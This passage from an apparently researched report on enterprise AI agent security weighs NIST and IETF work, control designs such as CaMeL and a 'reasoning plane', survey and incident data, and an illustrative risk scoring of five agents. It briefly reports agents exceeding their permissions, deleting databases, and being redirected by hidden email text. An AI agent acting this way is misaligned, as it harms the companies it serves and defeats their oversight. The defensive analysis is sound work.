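*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-5, reviews public comments on agent security. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Agreement among people who chose to comment doesn't show that the adapted controls work.

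The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, reached similar conclusions in June. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning that hostile text can't override. One design it covers, CaMeL, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. For the clerk's request, the program might read the invoice, match it to an order and pay it. Hidden text in the supplier's email couldn't add a step that edits the vendor record. The company would still need a rule against taking bank details from an email.

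The Forum leaves several problems open. Granting a permission for one task and then removing it works for a single payment but is awkward for an agent that updates a calendar every day. Closer monitoring can invade employees' privacy. People can't realistically review every output when many agents work in parallel. There are also no standard tests for many agent security problems, or for how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when nobody is attacking.

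Tallam's design is meant to handle harmful sequences of permitted actions, like the one that exposed the confidential budget. Today a company's network filter, login system, device checks and data controls may each approve an action without information about the whole task. Tallam would have one decision-maker, the *reasoning plane*, check the agent's plan, its chain of authority and its earlier actions. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) would enforce the decision. The reasoning plane could allow, deny, pause, modify, defer or roll back an action, narrow its permissions, or pass it to a person.

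Tallam built the core decision engine. In every trial, it limited delegated authority correctly and produced usable records, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. These trials test the engine's logic, and Tallam leaves testing the full system against a live agent benchmark for later work. The decision time also excludes enforcement, which Tallam estimates can take tens of milliseconds for identity checks and possibly seconds for detailed data checks.

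The design may also be hard to apply across companies. In a cloud Cowork session, Anthropic controls the sandbox and the network proxy, so a company's reasoning plane could act on them only through the settings Anthropic provides. Some actions also can't be rolled back, such as sending an email that an outsider has already read.

### Agent identity standards in late 2026

The standards that would connect these controls across vendors are unfinished. In February 2026, NIST was still asking, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should change with each task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a NIST conference session scheduled for 10 November. The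 listing still described the project to demonstrate agent identity as planned.

The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard itself, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless its authors renew it. They work for companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, so the proposal has support from businesses that could put it into practice.

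It also has many rivals. At a June meeting of the IETF group responsible for OAuth, one member reported 32 proposals about agents and delegation from the previous six months, which they had found using Claude. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) records complaints that people were offering solutions before agreeing on the problem. Participants wanted a better way to represent delegation to agents, and one identified audit as a gap. Kasselman expected some improvements to existing systems soon but thought replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade.

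In July, participants at another meeting strongly supported forming a group on communication between agents but rejected its proposed scope, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. A draft on credentials used by running programs was further along. It was in final review within the responsible IETF group that month, and its authors hoped to finish before the November meeting.

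Companies can act before all of this work is finished. OAuth and short-lived workload credentials are already widely used, and a company can require them in the systems it runs. Before signing a contract with a vendor that runs agents, it can ask whether the vendor's records name both the user and the agent, and how long a revoked token keeps working.

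## What counts, surveys and incident records say about which surface is riskiest

To decide which agents to secure first, a company would need three numbers for each surface: how many agents run there, how often one of them fails or falls to an attacker, and how much harm follows. The expected yearly loss on surface *s* is then

*L*ₛ = *N*ₛ × *r*ₛ × *h*ₛ

where *N* is the number of agents, *r* is the yearly number of incidents per agent and *h* is the average cost of an incident.

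An invented example shows why comparing risk takes the number of agents, the chance of an incident and the cost of one. Suppose a company has 1,000 coding agents on laptops, and each has a 1% chance a year of an incident that costs $2,000. The company can expect ten incidents a year, for a total loss of $20,000. Its one refund agent has a 5% chance a year of an incident that costs $1 million, for an expected loss of $50,000 a year. The laptops have nearly all the agents and nearly all the incidents, but the refund agent is the larger risk. Most published figures give only one of the three numbers, and often for something broader than agents.

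### How many agents each surface holds

Token Security reports that 68.6% of the agents in its customers' environments run on employees' computers, but it doesn't give the number of customers or agents behind this figure. Its count also includes unused agents. Of the chatbots with access to company systems, 65.4% had never run but still had that access.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey, gives a very different impression. Respondents most often said their organisations' agents were active in internal applications (56%), followed by business software (49%), cloud infrastructure (44%), data platforms (37%), software pipelines (35%) and endpoints or devices (34%).

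Both could be right, because Token Security counts agents and Baron counts organisations. A company with 500 coding agents on laptops and one agent in Salesforce counts once for laptops and once for business software in Baron's survey. Baron also asked which environments agents interact with, so an agent that runs on a vendor's servers and updates Salesforce may count under business software, cloud infrastructure or both. Respondents also can't report laptop agents they don't know about, and Canale and Soulis found that scans can easily miss them.

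Companies give only vague totals for their agents. In another survey, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. That range is too wide to be much use for working out a failure rate.

### What companies report in surveys

The Cloud Security Alliance ran both of these surveys and two others, all of IT and security professionals, between September 2025 and January 2026. Each survey's sponsor sells agent security or identity products, and three of the four sponsors helped write the questions. The results come from Baron, Cloud Security Alliance (2026), Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and Strata Identity's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026).

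| Sponsor | Responses | When | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata Identity | More than 285 | September and October 2025 | 18% were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents |
| Zenity | 445 | September and November 2025 | 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year |
| Token Security | 418 | January 2026 | 65% had an "agent-related" incident in the past year |
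| Aembit | 228 | January 2026 | 68% could not "very clearly" tell agents' actions from people's |

If both samples had been random, the gap between 47% and 65% would be far too large to be due to chance. Incidents may have become more common over the winter, but the surveys also reached different people and described incidents differently. An "agent-related incident" could include an agent deleting the wrong folder, which some respondents wouldn't call a security incident. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' access, cites a third survey in which 88% of organisations had a "confirmed or suspected" incident, but counting suspected incidents sets a much lower standard than counting only confirmed ones.

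Summaries can also exaggerate the answers. Baron's executive summary states that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" agents from people, but this group includes everyone who chose an answer weaker than "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it. Zenity's chief executive called agents exceeding their permissions "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", but in the survey behind that claim, 53% had seen it happen and 8% said it never did.

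The identity questions are more useful because they cover arrangements that a respondent can check. In Baron's survey, where respondents could choose several answers, 43% said their agents used shared service accounts, 31% said agents worked under a person's identity, and 52% reported workload identities. These answers suggest that many companies would struggle to shut off one agent without affecting other programs or people, but they don't show on which surface this problem is most common.

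Token Security's survey comes closest to a breakdown by place. In the past year, 82% of respondents had discovered an agent they hadn't known about. These agents were most often found in internal automation or scripts (51%), followed by AI platforms (47%), business software with built-in automation (40%) and developer-created workflows (40%). These categories don't match the five surfaces, because a developer's workflow might run on a laptop or a server. The figures also cover only discovered agents, and a company is more likely to discover an agent on a system it searches than on an employee's home computer.

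### IBM's breach figures

IBM's yearly breach study includes the cost of breaches, which most surveys leave out. The Ponemon Institute does the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsors and analyses it. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 43% had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% the year before. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

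Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the 43% isn't the share of all companies with a shadow AI incident. The figure also covers more than agents, since shadow AI includes an employee pasting customer records into a personal chatbot. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) instead describes the 43% as a share of security incidents rather than of organisations.

The earlier 20% is the share of organisations that answered yes to a question in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025): "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" Another 11% were unsure. A company could truthfully answer yes about an incident unrelated to the breach that brought it into the study, but the report describes the 20% as breaches caused by shadow AI. The two editions studied different organisations, and neither sample was random. The rise from 20% to 43% probably reflects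 some real change, but part of it may come from security teams getting better at recognising shadow AI.

The 2025 edition also sorts incidents by where the AI came from. Vendors' online services accounted for 29%, models trained in-house for 26%, open-source models for 26% and vendors' products on the company's own machines for 19%. IBM wrote in a heading that "most" incidents came from online services, but 29% is not a majority. Only 13% of the 600 organisations, about 78, had such an incident, so online services led in-house models by only two or three organisations. Failure rates can't be calculated from these shares without knowing how many companies use each kind of AI.

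In 2026 the share of organizations with a breach of their AI models or applications rose to 21%. The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins and other connections, and badly configured cloud systems, at 27% each. Prompt injection was a less common cause, but ComplexDiscovery reports that incidents involving it cost $5.89 million on average, compared with $4.37 million for those involving compromised connections.

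IBM found similar incident rates for open-source AI and AI from vendors. Its report *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that how companies secure AI matters more than whether they build or buy it. That is plausible, and it fits the failures at McHire and Salesloft. But IBM compares suppliers, and a company can run either kind of AI on several surfaces, so the comparison doesn't show which surface is riskiest.

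### What incident records can count

Incident databases record individual events, so in principle someone could sort them by surface. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to September 2026. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation. Several reports of one event count as one record, and so does a campaign with many victims, so a theft like Drift's, with more than 700 potential victims, counts the same as one deleted database.

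Harm counts as real only if someone suffered a consequence, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration. Of the 487 records, 285 are flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only five of those involved real harm. The other 202 are attacks seen in use and failures without an attacker, and 179 of them did real harm. A surface that attracts many researchers can therefore have many records but very few victims.

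Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm. Removing the 75 records from a single security blog, none of which involved real harm, raises this to 31%. In 113 of the registry's 487 records, it is debatable whether the agent acted, was only a target, or only gave advice that a person followed. Depending on how Kumar and colleagues classify those cases, real harm appears in 27% to 42% of the records in which an agent acted.

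The registry labels records by twelve attack surfaces, which don't correspond to the five places where agents run. A recount by place would need a rule for incidents that cross places. The Vercel breach, for instance, could go under the outside account where it began, the business software it passed through or the customer product where the harm occurred. Even then, the totals wouldn't show which place is riskiest. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry can't supply failure rates, because it doesn't count the agents that ran without an incident.

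Databases also differ in how much of the harm they record involved no attacker. Wang, Alam and colleagues found no attacker in 86% of their harmful incidents. In the registry, failures without an attacker make up 87 of the 184 harmful records, or 47%. The registry includes attacks on AI systems in which no agent acted, which may explain part of the difference. A company that consulted only one of these collections could misjudge whether to worry more about attackers or mistakes.

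General AI incident databases depend heavily on the press. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) combines 9,705 news articles from three of them: the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. These databases can record only what a journalist heard about and thought worth reporting.

Law firms and insurers see some incidents that never become public. *The Risk Remains (Mostly) the Same* (Kobus, 2026) draws on cases at the law firm BakerHostetler. AI's role in them seemed limited when the firm began its analysis in December 2025, but by March 2026 Kobus thought it had passed a tipping point. Kobus mainly describes criminals' use of AI, not failures of clients' agents. Case files sorted by where the agent ran, with the losses recorded, would be more useful for ranking the surfaces than another opinion survey.

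### Why some failures are easier to see

Public records probably understate the risk on servers and uncontrolled devices compared with customer products. When a customer product fails, customers notice, and the company may have to notify regulators, as Meta did in Maine. If a backend agent deletes a table and engineers quickly restore it, nobody outside the company needs to know. The PocketOS deletion became widely known because the company's founder wrote about it. If an employee's personal agent leaks data, even the company may never learn of it.

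Business software is overrepresented in counts of known flaws because so many researchers examine Microsoft and Salesforce products. A flaw in an agent that one company built for itself affects fewer people and may never get a name.

Scoring agents by their design avoids some of this. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage could follow and how good their defences were. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer's screen were the riskiest classes. Assistants in office software and agents for business processes were among the best defended. This suggests that managed computers are riskier than business software, at least per agent. But Token Security considers backend agents the most exposed to prompt injection, because they read outsiders' messages and often work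 without human approval.

Neelou and colleagues report that whether an agent can execute tools explains 76% of the variation in potential damage. They assigned the damage scores themselves, so the 76% figure may partly reflect their scoring formula. Public evidence supported only 17% of the credit they gave for defences, and the rest depends on claims that outsiders can't check. They also warn that an agent with no known flaws may never have been examined.

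### Attacks made with agents

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a noticeable rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers used penetration-testing tools to search for systems exposed to the internet and quickly try weak passwords, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) adds that they ran these tools on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to other models. Some victims' services went down, and attackers broke into other systems. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses was new.

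These attackers brought their own agents, so a company that has never used an agent could be a victim. The rise is therefore weak evidence of which of a company's own agents is riskiest. But it makes some existing mistakes more urgent to fix, because the attackers' agents can find a model server without a password or an OpenClaw panel with the password "a".

According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 attributes 88% of incidents at large organisations to four routes: public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and remote services. An attacker could reach an agent by any of these routes, but the categories don't show whether an agent was involved.

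IBM counts attacks that use AI separately from attacks on AI. In its 2026 study, one in four malicious breaches involved attackers using AI, mostly for deepfakes and malware, while 21% of organisations had a breach of their own AI models or applications. These percentages shouldn't be added together because some breaches may belong to both groups. The ReLeak researchers, for example, used agents to write hostile prompts for Copilot.

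### One company with five agents

A company can still compare its own agents without industry-wide failure rates. The following scores are illustrative, for an invented American online shop with one agent on each surface:

- *Customer product.* A refund agent takes messages from anyone and can pay out the shop's entire $400,000 refund account.
- *Business software.* An office assistant reads outside emails and every file that a senior manager can open.
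- *Managed computer.* A coding agent works in a sandbox and can propose changes but not merge them.
- *Company server.* A stock agent updates the product database from suppliers' price lists. It could erase the database, but engineers could restore it within hours from a backup in a separate account.
- *Uncontrolled device.* An employee's OpenClaw at home has access to one work mailbox.

Each of the four scores runs from 1 to 5, and a higher score is always worse. The last one measures how hard the effect is to undo.

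| Agent | Reachable surface | Untrusted input | Maximum completed effect | Difficulty of reversal | Total | Total with refund cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 17 | 14 |
| Office assistant | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Personal agent | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Stock agent | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The refund agent initially ranks first. The shop then sets its payment system to refuse any refund above $50 and to stop the agent after 200 refunds until a person has reviewed them. A thief can now take at most $10,000 (200 × $50) before the review. The agent's score for maximum completed effect falls from 5 to 2, which moves it to third place, behind the office assistant and the personal agent. Its other scores stay the same because it still takes messages from strangers, can read orders and sends money that is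 hard to recover.

The $10,000 limit holds only if the payment system counts refunds across all customers. If it counts each customer separately, a thief could get around the limit by opening more accounts. The agent also has to stay stopped until someone has checked the refunds, because if the count resets automatically every night, the shop could lose $10,000 a day. The cap also adds work for staff, who must handle every genuine refund above $50. If the shop makes 40 smaller refunds a day, someone will need to review them every five days.

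The totals count a point for untrusted input the same as a point for damage, and no data justify that choice. If the shop ranked its agents by maximum completed effect alone, the stock agent would rank first once the cap was in place. The scores also leave out how often each agent is likely to fail, and they depend on details that the shop has to check. If the stock agent could delete the backup too, as happened at PocketOS, its score for reversal might rise from 2 to 5, which would bring its total to 16, the same as the office assistant's.
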